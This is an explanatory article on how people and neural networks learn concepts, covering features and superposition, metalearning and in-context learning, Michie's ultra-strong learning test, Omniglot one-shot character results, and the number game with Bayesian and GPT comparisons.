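# How neural networks and people learn concepts, and why features learned by machines are hard to teach to people

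## Concepts, features, and how learning and teaching are measured

Concept learning is the process of learning from examples how to sort new cases or act on them. Psychologists study it in children and adults, and computer scientists study it in artificial neural networks. These networks are programs made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections that have adjustable numbers called weights. People often learn a concept from one or a few examples, while networks have usually needed far more. Yet a network can become better than experts at a task, using methods that no expert could describe. Some researchers therefore study why networks need so much data, and others study whether people can learn from the networks.

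A good running example is the Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle whose rider stands on a platform between the wheels and holds an upright bar. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) uses it to illustrate how few examples people need. Someone who has seen a single Segway can pick out others from among similar-looking objects. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) said that human learning differed from the best algorithms of the time in its richness and efficiency. Algorithms have improved greatly since then, so repeating the comparison requires new measurements and careful use of terms.

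### Concepts and features

A concept is a unit of knowledge, named or not, that lets its holder sort new cases or act on them. The phrase "unit of knowledge" comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study of what chess grandmasters can learn from a chess program. In that study, a concept must help with some task and be minimal, meaning that it contains no irrelevant information. For example, the concept of a Segway leaves out the scratch on one machine's left wheel and keeps what applies to other Segways. Someone who remembers only that the scratched machine was a Segway has a memory but not the concept.

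A feature is a property of the input that a network computes internally and uses for its output, whether or not people have a word for it. Many different features can support the same classification. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) distinguishes four strategies that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use shape, which defines the classes. It could use other cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, or cues that predict well but that people ignore, such as the texture sweaters typically have. It could also use accidental regularities in the data set, such as the background. Similarly, a Segway detector could use the two wheels side by side, the upright bar, a fine pattern in the tyre rubber, or the city pavement on which tourists tend to ride Segways. All of these would be features, but only some match a concept that people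 use to recognise Segways.

Researchers disagree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they apply the word to single neurons, directions in a network's internal space, elements of a dictionary that a second network learns, and parts of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves it for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. This definition is convenient for finding familiar concepts in a network, but it excludes features for which people have no concept. The broader usage allows such features and is close to that of *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), where a feature is a specific pattern in the input that a layer encodes.

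What does it mean for a layer to encode a pattern? When a photograph enters the network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the activation vector. A tiny layer with three units might produce (0.9, 0.1, 2.3) for one photograph and (0.2, 1.7, 0.4) for another; real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. The list fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units, and many researchers treat features as directions in that space. On this view the activation vector $z$ for an input $x$ is a weighted sum,

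$$z = f_1(x)\,\phi_1 + f_2(x)\,\phi_2 + \dots$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$ and the number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input shows it. A photograph that shows the upright bar clearly and the wheels faintly would have a large coefficient on the bar direction and a small one on the wheel direction.

A layer can hold more features than it has units because the features' directions need not be perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. They interfere with one another a little, but this is tolerable if only a few are active at once. Layers with many dimensions have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated things, so examining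 the units one at a time won't produce a list of the network's concepts. All of this assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues, who rely on this assumption, call it strong but point to a surprising amount of evidence for it. They grant that it may cause them to miss concepts stored in some other way.

Engineers used to choose the features themselves. For a Segway detector, they would have written one routine to find circles, another to find vertical bars, and a rule to combine the two. End-to-end learning instead trains the whole network from raw input to final output, with no human-specified steps in between. Engineers supply pixels and correct labels, and training adjusts every layer at once. Irie and Lake note that this has worked better than hand-written programs even for telling dogs from cats. The network also develops its own intermediate steps. *A Mathematical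 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how networks trained only to label photographs developed internal representations of fur, car windows, wheels and car bodies. These features have familiar names, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the others will.

### Priors, practice and sample efficiency

One photograph of a Segway fits many rules, such as "anything red" (if that Segway is red), "anything on a pavement" and "anything with this scratch". People hardly consider such rules because they bring a prior, which is what a learner assumes or knows before seeing the examples, whether built in or learned earlier. Lake and colleagues write of "start-up software" that is present early in infancy. Infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. Babies may be born with this knowledge or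 pick it up very early, but either way they have it long before they see a Segway. An adult also knows about wheels, handlebars and vehicles, and so assumes that the new object carries a person and expects its colour to vary.

A network with random starting weights begins with much less prior knowledge, but its design can still build in some assumptions. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at many places in an image, which builds in the assumption that a wheel on the left looks like a wheel on the right.

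Sample efficiency is how much performance a learner gains per example, or per unit of experience. In an invented example, a person recognises nine Segways in ten after seeing one photograph, and a network needs five hundred photographs to reach the same score. The person is the more sample-efficient learner of that concept. This may be because the person has a better learning method or only because they started with a better prior, and much of the argument over human and machine learning is about which explanation is right. For language, Irie and Lake put the input of the best models in the trillions of words and that of children in the millions.

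A learner can also acquire a prior by practising. Metalearning is practice on many related learning tasks, so that the next one needs fewer examples. In the set-up that Irie and Lake describe, each practice task, or episode, has three parts: some demonstrations, a query, and the correct answer to the query. One episode might pair a kettle with the label A, a unicycle with B and a canoe with C, and then present a new photograph of a canoe. The correct answer is C. In the next episode the objects are different, or the labels have changed places. Training adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to raise the probability

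$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{demonstrations, query}).$$

Because the labels keep changing, storing "canoe means C" in the weights does not help. The network can raise its score across episodes only by learning a general procedure for reading the demonstrations and applying them. When a Segway first appears, under label B, the network can sort new Segways after one photograph. Researchers have run such episodes on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and on other image sets. Irie and Lake acknowledge that a network that has practised on one family of tasks will probably not carry the skill over to a very different one.

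### Training and in-context learning

Training means learning by changing a network's weights. The usual algorithm, backpropagation, calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each adjustment has little effect, so training takes many examples. In-context learning is learning within one task from the model's input, with the weights unchanged. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) gives a simple example in which a language model receives "strawberry" paired with "red" and "banana" paired with "yellow", then "plum", and supplies the colour. The examples alter only the model's activations, so they have no effect once they are removed from the input.

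Their experiments also show how much in-context learning depends on earlier training. They built a task from 64 items that varied in two properties, comparable to the length and tilt of a line, with eight values of each. The network was given 32 labelled items and had to classify the rest. In one version, a simple rule on one property determined the category, while in the other the category depended on both properties together. A network with random weights could not learn from the 32 examples when they were given only as input. It learned the task only when training changed its weights. A network first trained by metalearning on similar rule-based tasks did well on new rule-based tasks with its weights frozen, but did poorly when the category depended on both properties.

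The two processes also worked best with examples in different orders. Training worked better when examples of the two categories were shuffled, because a long run of one category overwrote what the network had learned about the other. In-context learning worked better when each category came in its own block. Russin and colleagues attribute this to their use of blocks in the practice tasks, so it is not a general property of in-context learning.

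Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" in 2020, according to *Nested Learning* (2025), for language models that pick up a task from a few examples or an instruction. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the phenomenon itself to networks from 2001 and ideas from the early 1990s, and objects to the habit of treating it as a slightly magical property of large language models. Next-word prediction already has the form of a metalearning task, because the correct word arrives just after each prediction and a model that uses what it has just read predicts better. The stored weights don't change, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a standard building block of language models, processing a query with examples in front of it is mathematically equivalent to processing the query alone with slightly different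 weights. That difference lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input.

The number of examples a model needs to learn a concept can therefore be counted in two ways. Suppose a model sees one photograph of a Segway and then finds the other Segways in a set of new photographs. It needed only one example in context, but its ability to use that example came from training on an enormous body of data. That data may well have contained Segways, in which case the photograph did little more than indicate which known concept the user had in mind. A person who learns from one Segway also draws on a lifetime of seeing wheels and vehicles. Comparing the person's one example with the model's whole training set is unfair to the model because it leaves out that earlier experience, while comparing it with the model's one example in context leaves out the model's enormous training data. A fair comparison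 should set new examples against new examples and prior experience against prior experience, and preferably use a concept that neither learner has met.

### Michie's three grades and the teaching test

All of this concerns what the learner can do. In 1988 the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed to grade machine learning also by what it gives to people. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out the three grades:

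- Weak: the machine's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- Strong: the machine also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form, such as explicit rules.
- Ultra-strong: the machine also teaches the hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who studied the training data alone.

Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts even AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in this category. A Segway detector that gets better with more photographs is a weak learner. If it also produced the rule "two wheels side by side and an upright bar", it would be a strong learner. To be ultra-strong, it would have to make people better at spotting Segways.

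For thirty years nobody documented a test of the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues blame the lack of any working measure of whether a person has understood a machine's hypothesis, and they borrowed one from schools, where a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. In their version adults study either a set of examples or the rules that a machine learned from those examples. The material then goes away, and the participants classify new cases. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison into a single number:

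$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

Here $C_{ex}$ is the mean score of people who received the machine's explanation, and $C$ is the mean score of people who studied examples alone. The result is positive if the explanation helped people and negative if it made them do worse.

Here is the test with invented numbers. A network has learned to tell genuine Segways from close imitations. Forty volunteers split at random into two groups of twenty. One group studies thirty labelled photographs; the other receives an explanation that the network's makers extracted from it. Everyone then sorts the same fifty new photographs. The examples-only group averages 31 correct, or 62%, and the explanation group 38, or 76%:

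$$E_{ex} = 76 - 62 = 14 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the explanation group had averaged 28 correct, or 56%, the effect would have been −6 points. The calculation doesn't use the network's own accuracy, which could be 99% in either case.

The comparison group is essential because people may improve without an explanation. If both groups had scored 55% before the lesson, the explanation group would have gained 21 points and the comparison group 7, so only 14 points could be credited to the explanation. If individual scores typically differ from their group's mean by about 15 points, two groups of twenty will often differ by around 5 points by chance. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a gap of −6, but is unlikely to explain one of 14. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, treat a positive score as necessary but also want statistical tests. They allow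 the explanation to take any form, including text, pictures and logic programs.

Teaching can even consist of more examples. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters with prototypes, which are examples chosen because they show a concept strongly. A test of this teaching would have to compare prototypes with other examples, and would measure how much the machine's choice of examples helps people learn.

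### When a feature lies outside people's priors

People can learn what a Segway is from one photograph because their priors exclude nearly every rule that would fit it. If the network's best feature is one of those excluded rules, such as the fine pattern in the tyre rubber, the same priors that help people learn quickly would steer their attention away from it. Schut and colleagues, who studied the chess program AlphaZero, suspect something similar happens in chess, where people develop biases about which concepts matter in a given position and the program formed its own.

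Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and propose new words for machine concepts that have none. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might also work, but doubt that people could think or talk efficiently with a paragraph in place of a word. They also concede that a name lets people refer to a concept but does not make them understand it. For people to understand it, the concept must be one they can grasp with help, though not alone. Experiments would have to determine how far help can extend a person's priors, and what happens when a machine's feature lies outside the assumptions that may let people learn quickly.

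## Learning handwritten characters from one example

Letters from an unfamiliar alphabet are useful for comparing people with machines because they are new to both. After seeing one Balinese letter, an adult who reads only English can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, copy it, guess how the pen moved, and invent another letter that would fit the same alphabet. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) turned these abilities into tests and introduced a model that did about as well as people on most of them, with far fewer errors than the neural networks of the time. Researchers have since debated why the model did better than those networks.

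### Omniglot and its five tasks

The tests use Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some alphabets belong to real languages, such as Hebrew and Korean, and others come from television shows and games. Lake and colleagues took the printed characters from a website and paid online workers to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Each character has 20 drawings, and each drawing comes with a recording of the cursor's path. Models could learn from the 964 characters in 30 background alphabets. The test characters came from the other 20 alphabets.

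There are five tasks:

- recognise a character after seeing it once
- split a character into pen strokes, in the order a person would draw them
- draw new examples of a character after seeing it once
- invent a character in the style of a given alphabet
- invent a character with no alphabet as a guide.

People can do all of these tasks with the same knowledge of a character, so the challenge is to build one model that does them all.

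In the recognition test, a participant saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all in another person's handwriting. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. The choice is harder because characters from one alphabet often resemble each other. Forty people each took ten trials, one per alphabet, so nobody saw the same character twice.

### How the program model works

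Bayesian Program Learning, the method of Lake and colleagues, represents each character as a short program for drawing it. For example, the program for a vertical line with a short bar sticking out to the right from its middle could be "draw a line downwards, lift the pen, go back to the middle of that line and draw a short line to the right". Each run of the program gives a slightly different drawing, just as a person writes a letter slightly differently each time.

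A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts. Brief pauses divide it into simpler movements, called sub-strokes, and the model picks each of these from a library of 1,250 basic movements. It then decides where the stroke begins. A stroke can begin at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or at a place that has nothing to do with the others. The probability of a whole program $\psi$ is

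$$P(\psi) = P(\kappa)\prod_{i=1}^{\kappa} P(S_i)\,P(R_i \mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of strokes, $S_i$ is stroke number $i$, and $R_i$ is its relation to the strokes before it. This is the model's prior. It gives a high probability to characters that people would plausibly draw and a low one to odd tangles of ink.

The numbers in the prior come from the background alphabets. Their pen recordings contain about 55,000 sub-strokes, which an algorithm sorted into the 1,250 basic movements. The recordings also show which movements tend to follow which, and that people usually start drawing near the top left. The model estimates that half of all strokes begin somewhere along an earlier one. To learn how much two drawings of the same character usually differ, the model fits a program to one drawing and measures how far the strokes must change to fit another.

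When the model receives one image of a new character, it has to infer the pen movements that produced it. It thins the lines to one pixel wide, then traces them up to 150 times with an imaginary pen that tends to go straight on at junctions. Each tracing gives a candidate program. The model keeps the five most probable programs and adjusts their curves to match the image more closely.

To judge whether a second image shows the same character, the model takes each of the five programs and bends its strokes to fit the second image as well as it can. Leaving out some refinements, the score is

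$$\text{score} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \, \max_{\theta}\, P(I \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \psi_k)$$

Here $I$ is the second image, $\psi_k$ is one of the five programs, and $\theta$ is the bent version of its strokes. The weight $w_k$ is larger for programs that explained the first image well. $P(I \mid \theta)$ is high when the bent strokes would leave ink where the image has it, and $P(\theta \mid \psi_k)$ falls as the strokes need more bending. The model calculates a score for each of the 20 candidates and chooses the highest. (It also runs the comparison in the other direction, from the second image to the first, because this worked better in pilot tests.)

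Suppose the second image shows the line and bar again, with the bar a little longer. The program fits after a small adjustment, so the score is high. If the image shows a capital T, the bar has to move to the top of the line and extend to the left, which is very improbable given how people vary their drawings. In one example in the paper, the matching image scored −646, while two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. The scores are logarithms, so these gaps correspond to enormous ratios of probability.

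### The scores of 2015

People chose wrongly in at most 4.5% of trials. Their true error rate may be lower, since they answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy. The program model's error rate was 3.3%. Over 400 trials, that is about 13 mistakes, compared with 18 for people, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A simple convolutional network, trained to name the 964 background characters from 18 drawings of each, got 13.5% wrong. On new characters, it compared the images' activation vectors and picked the most similar pair. A Siamese network, which trains on pairs of images to say whether they show the same character, got 8.0% wrong. It also had distorted copies of the training images and ten more alphabets for validation. A method that only measured the distance between the shapes in two images got 38.8% wrong, so both networks had learned something useful about characters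 in general. The Siamese network still made roughly twice as many mistakes as people, and the simple convolutional network roughly three times as many.

### Five alphabets instead of thirty

Because few people can write in thirty alphabets, Lake and colleagues also trained their model and the simple network on only five, averaging the results from two different sets of five. Four years later, in *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed other researchers' work with the data and ran the same test on a prototypical network, a metalearning network that learns to give similar activation vectors to drawings of the same character. It labels a new drawing by finding the class with the nearest average vector.

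| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Program model | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | not reported |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The five-alphabet column is more informative because it is closer to the experience a person brings to the task. Going from 30 alphabets to five reduced the background set from 964 characters to about 146. The program model's error rate rose by less than a percentage point, while the prototypical network's more than doubled, to almost one trial in three. A score after 30 alphabets reflects both a learner's ability to use one example and a great deal of practice, and the smaller set removes most of that practice.

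The comparison still isn't quite even, because the networks were trained only on those 146 characters, whereas someone who knows one or two alphabets has also spent years looking at objects and drawing them. The program model was trained on no more images than the networks, but its designers had built in knowledge of pens, strokes and ink. The five-alphabet test therefore measures how much practice with characters each learner needs beyond what it started with, which differed greatly between learners.

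Most of the networks that seemed to be catching up with people quickly between 2016 and 2018 took an easier version of the test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. Researchers also enlarged the training set by rotating each character and counting each rotated copy as a new character. The prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version and 13.7% on the original. One network, the attentive recurrent comparator, beat people on characters from a single alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5%. It repeatedly compares parts of two images, and it trained on four times as many characters, along with distorted copies. By 2018, a network could learn to recognise new characters at least as well as people, but only after far more practice with characters than any person gets.

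### Can judges pick out the machine's drawings?

For the other four tasks, Lake and colleagues ran what they called visual Turing tests. Judges saw work by people next to work by the model and had to say which was the model's. Judges who can't tell the two apart would be right 50% of the time. For the stroke-splitting task, the judges watched films of a character appearing stroke by stroke.

| Task | Judges' accuracy | Judges reliably better than guessing |
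|---|---|---|
| New examples of a character | 52% | 3 of 48 |
| Films of the strokes | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| New characters in an alphabet's style | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| New characters without a guide | 51% | 2 of 25 |

In each of 49 trials, judges compared nine new examples drawn by people with nine drawn by the machine. They regularly saw their scores, but nearly all of them were still close to guessing at the end. They found it easier to tell the human and machine films apart.

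The judges' 49% accuracy on new characters in an alphabet's style is less impressive for the model than it looks. Besides the 8 judges who were reliably right, another 10 reliably mistook the machine's drawings for people's, so about half the judges could see a difference between the two sets. In a control experiment, the researchers showed the model's characters beside the wrong alphabets, and accuracy was again 49%, so the judges were hardly using style. Lake and colleagues do cite a separate experiment in which the model captured an alphabet's style about as well as people did. In both tasks that involved inventing characters, the researchers gave people only three seconds to draw each one, to prevent elaborate characters that would obviously be human work. The tasks therefore showed only that the model could pass for a person drawing something simple in a hurry.

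Neural networks had not come close to this by 2019. Lake and colleagues found that some networks produced convincing new examples of some characters, though nobody had tested the drawings on judges. These networks also tended to blur the strokes, or to vary a character too much or too little.

### Which part of the model did the work?

Lake and colleagues credit the model's performance to three principles. Compositionality means building characters from parts that other characters can reuse. Causality means representing how a pen produces the image as well as how the image looks. Learning to learn means taking a prior from earlier concepts, here from the background alphabets. The researchers tested these claims by rerunning the model with parts disabled.

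The evidence for compositionality is good. When the model had to draw each character as one continuous curve instead of separate strokes, its recognition error rate rose from 3.3% to 14.0%, and judges could tell its new examples from human-drawn ones 65% of the time, up from 52%.

How much learning to learn helped depended on what the model had learned. Tripling the variation the model allowed between drawings of the same character raised errors to 11.0% and judges' accuracy to 80%. The amount of variation therefore matters, but tripling it was a deliberately bad setting, and a sensible guess might have done much better. Removing the learned preferences for certain movements, starting points and ways of joining strokes hardly changed recognition, with 3.5% errors. The library of 1,250 movements, which accounts for most of what the model took from the background alphabets, was almost irrelevant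 to recognising characters. That may be why five alphabets were nearly as good as thirty. The preferences did matter for inventing characters. When they were removed, judges picked out the machine's characters 69% of the time if the machine had an alphabet to follow and 64% if it did not.

Causality is the hardest of the three to assess, because no experiment removed the pen and its strokes from the model. Scrambling the order and direction of the strokes raised judges' accuracy on the films from 59% to 71%, but those films are meant to show stroke order. For recognition, the argument for causality rests on the model's lead over networks that lacked pen strokes but also differed from it in many other ways.

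### Built-in priors or learned ones?

The program model may have won because its designers built in knowledge of how writing works. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that causal representations are "prewired" in the model, and write that a deeper kind of learning might one day construct them. The model also learned from both pen recordings and images, while the networks had only images. Its lead over them is therefore weak evidence about which learning method is better, but it does show how much a learner can get from one example if it starts with the right assumptions.

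The model's designers reply that people also start with prior knowledge. Adults have been writing since childhood, and there is behavioural evidence that they recognise new characters partly by working out how to draw them. The model is therefore a reasonable picture of an adult, but it does not explain how adults acquire this knowledge. Lake and colleagues suggest giving the recognition task to infants, who can categorise what they see before they can scribble. If infants did well, knowledge of drawing could not be essential to recognition.

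Later models needed less built-in knowledge. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept the idea of strokes on a canvas but used neural networks to learn what the strokes look like and how they depend on each other. Trained on the 30 alphabets, their model had an error rate of 5.7%. They attribute the original model's better score to its strict rules for joining strokes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, in which the original model had an error rate of 3.5% without those rules. Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, built a model that learned to draw from images alone, without pen recordings. It matched the best results of the time on the Omniglot tasks they tried, though it also assumes that drawings consist of strokes.

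Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, went further by using no background alphabets. Their method treats the dark pixels of one image as a cloud of points, divides the cloud into a few overlapping blobs, and samples new points from them. To invent characters, it generates variations and trains a small network on them. Its recognition accuracy was below the best, but judges generally could not tell its drawings from people's. Evidently, a model can produce passable new characters without representing how a pen draws them. The method still assumes that a character consists of a few local parts, so it supports the case for compositionality more than that for causality.

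The other reply is that networks can acquire the priors they need through practice. Irie and Lake argue that conventional training doesn't reward a network for becoming good at learning from one example, whereas metalearning does. On this view, the simple convolutional network scored poorly in 2015 because it had practised naming 964 fixed characters, and its scores are weak evidence about what networks can do. Lake is also an author of the program model.

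The Omniglot scores partly support Irie and Lake's view. With enough characters to practise on, metalearning reduced the prototypical network's error rate on the original test from 13.7% to 6.0%, without any knowledge of pens. But the same network did worst of all when it had only five alphabets to practise on, and Irie and Lake give no new Omniglot results that would change this. They also acknowledge that researchers have to design the practice tasks, and that they know of no successful metalearning network whose practice resembled a child's experience. Such a network would be the best test of their view. There is some evidence that children get this kind of practice at learning, since they get better at learning words as they grow, and studies have linked their experience to better learning from few examples.

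Both sides agree that learning a character from one example requires a strong prior. They disagree on whether a network with no built-in strokes or parts could learn that prior from ordinary experience. A network trained on years of everyday visual experience before the five alphabets might do much better than one trained on only 146 characters, but none of the networks in these comparisons had that earlier training.

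### Later generative models and current multimodal models

Most later work on generation has dealt only with drawing new examples of a character. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (2022), Boutin, Singhal and colleagues scored networks on how varied their drawings were and how often a classifier recognised them. Generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network, drew recognisable characters that were too alike. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild images, drew more varied characters that were harder to recognise. With the right settings, some models came close to the human drawings on both measures. This test was easier than the original because the networks had trained on all but three characters from each alphabet. A classifier also replaced the human judges.

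Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that their one-shot drawings were closer to people's than those of the two older kinds of network, but still didn't match people's. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) brought diffusion models closer still by changing how they compress images, and found similar trends on Omniglot.

Nobody appears to have run a current multimodal model, which takes in both images and text, on all five Omniglot tasks, and no other single model seems to have completed all five since 2015. Feinman and Lake left out inventing characters in an alphabet's style and did not have judges evaluate their model's drawings. Zou and Kurtz left out splitting characters into strokes, which they considered less central.

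The nearest current evidence comes from other kinds of image, and it is mixed. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) gave models one picture that showed a new concept and a few that did not. The pictures showed invented animals with unusual combinations of shape, texture and pattern, and one of these properties defined the concept. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6%, where guessing gives 50%, and both learned the concepts in context. However, the instructions supplied part of the prior by telling the models that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept, and the scores were substantially lower without this help.

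A model may also do well only because it learned the categories in training. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) tested this by giving a multimodal model five example images of each of ten classes and replacing the class names with arbitrary labels. On four sets of closely related classes, accuracy stayed about as high as with the real names, so the model could match images by appearance alone. Its training data may still have included similar images. On another set, where the model scored close to chance without examples, it did learn from the five examples per class.

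Multimodal models have had more trouble with images made of parts, such as characters. *KamonBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, both since superseded, on Japanese family crests, which combine standard motifs and frames according to rules. Each model was shown five labelled crests and then had to describe 20 new ones in Japanese. Claude got none right and GPT got one, although both sometimes named a part correctly. Two small networks trained on the data set made one error between them. In a separate exercise, people with no knowledge of crests learned some of the rules from a few examples, and two of them made no mistakes.

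Testing today's models on the five Omniglot tasks would require new characters. The images and pen recordings have been public since 2015, so the test characters may have been in a model's training data.

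## Inferring a number rule from one to four examples

In the number game, a hidden rule, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45", picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees one to four numbers that fit the rule and judges which others fit it too. Joshua Tenenbaum, who later helped design Bayesian Program Learning, devised the game in the late 1990s. It requires much less background knowledge than recognising a new handwritten character, which draws on more knowledge of pens, strokes and alphabets than anyone could list. Researchers can therefore write down the rules a learner might consider and calculate how plausible each should be after each example.

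In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum had eight people rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong with the examples they had seen. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three steps outside their range.

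None of these answers follows from logic alone, because 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even and all under 80. Tenenbaum explained people's choices with a Bayesian model, which weighs every rule by how well it accounts for the examples and how plausible it was beforehand.

### The size principle

If the hidden rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for four examples in a row to be powers of two. To measure the coincidence, assume that each example is a random draw from the numbers that fit the rule, with every such number equally likely. If the rule $h$ covers $|h|$ numbers, the chance of drawing any particular one is $1/|h|$. Independent draws multiply, so the likelihood of a set $X$ of $n$ examples is

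$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

if every example fits the rule, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle: among rules that fit the examples, those covering fewer numbers have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

"Powers of two" covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), while "even numbers" covers fifty. After the single example 16, the likelihoods are 1/6 and 1/50, a ratio of about 8 to 1 in favour of powers of two. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is

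$$\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1.$$

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) also count 1 as a power of two. That makes seven numbers and lowers the ratios to about 7 and 2,600, which hardly affects the argument.

### How the prior enters

The size principle would be a poor guide on its own. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers just four numbers, and all four are in the set 16, 8, 2 and 64. Its likelihood is $(1/4)^4$, about five times that of "powers of two". People ignore such a rule because it is contrived, and in a Bayesian model the prior does the same job. The probability of a rule after the examples is proportional to likelihood times prior:

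$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(X \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The simpler rule, "powers of two", remains more probable than the contrived rule as long as its prior probability is more than 5 times as high. Tenenbaum's model leaves out the contrived rule altogether.

A prior can also favour the broader rule. Suppose a learner considers only "even numbers" and "powers of two", and starts out thinking "even numbers" is ten times as likely as "powers of two". The number 24 is even but not a power of two, so the probability that it fits the rule equals the probability the learner gives to "even numbers".

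| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio for powers of two | Odds after including the prior | Probability that 24 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 | 55% |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 | 13% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 to 1 | 482 to 1 | 0.2% |

After one example, the prior nearly cancels the evidence. After four, even a strong initial preference for even numbers makes little difference.

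Tenenbaum's full model considers 5,083 rules: 33 mathematical ones, such as multiples, powers and numbers ending in the same digit, and 5,050 intervals, such as "16 to 23". Half of the prior probability is shared equally among the mathematical rules. The other half is divided among the intervals, with the most going to those about ten numbers long. To judge a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 are only about 2.4 times as probable under the interval from 16 to 23 as under the slightly wider one from 15 to 24. Many intervals therefore remain plausible, and the sum falls gradually with distance from the examples, as people's ratings did.

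The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle it accounted for 74%, and a version that always picked the smallest rule that fit the examples accounted for 47%.

### GPT in the same game

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people, this kind of Bayesian model and GPT-o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The human answers came from a data set that Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published in 2016. As Padmanabhan and colleagues describe it, 606 people gave yes-or-no answers for 255 sets of one to four examples, with about twelve people judging each number. Bazigaran and Sohn gave GPT the same 255 sets, with brief instructions to answer yes or no directly, and asked it about every number from 1 to 100. They repeated this ten times and calculated how often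 GPT accepted each number.

They compared the resulting patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for GPT.

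GPT differed most from people and the Bayesian model after one example. When that example was 10, 15 or 43, GPT accepted little besides that number, while people and the Bayesian model also gave some weight to nearby numbers and to rules such as "multiples of 5". With two examples far apart, 70 and 15, all three picked out a rule that fitted both numbers. GPT moved closer to the Bayesian model as it saw more examples, and with four it was about as close as people were. People stayed about equally close to the model however many examples they saw.

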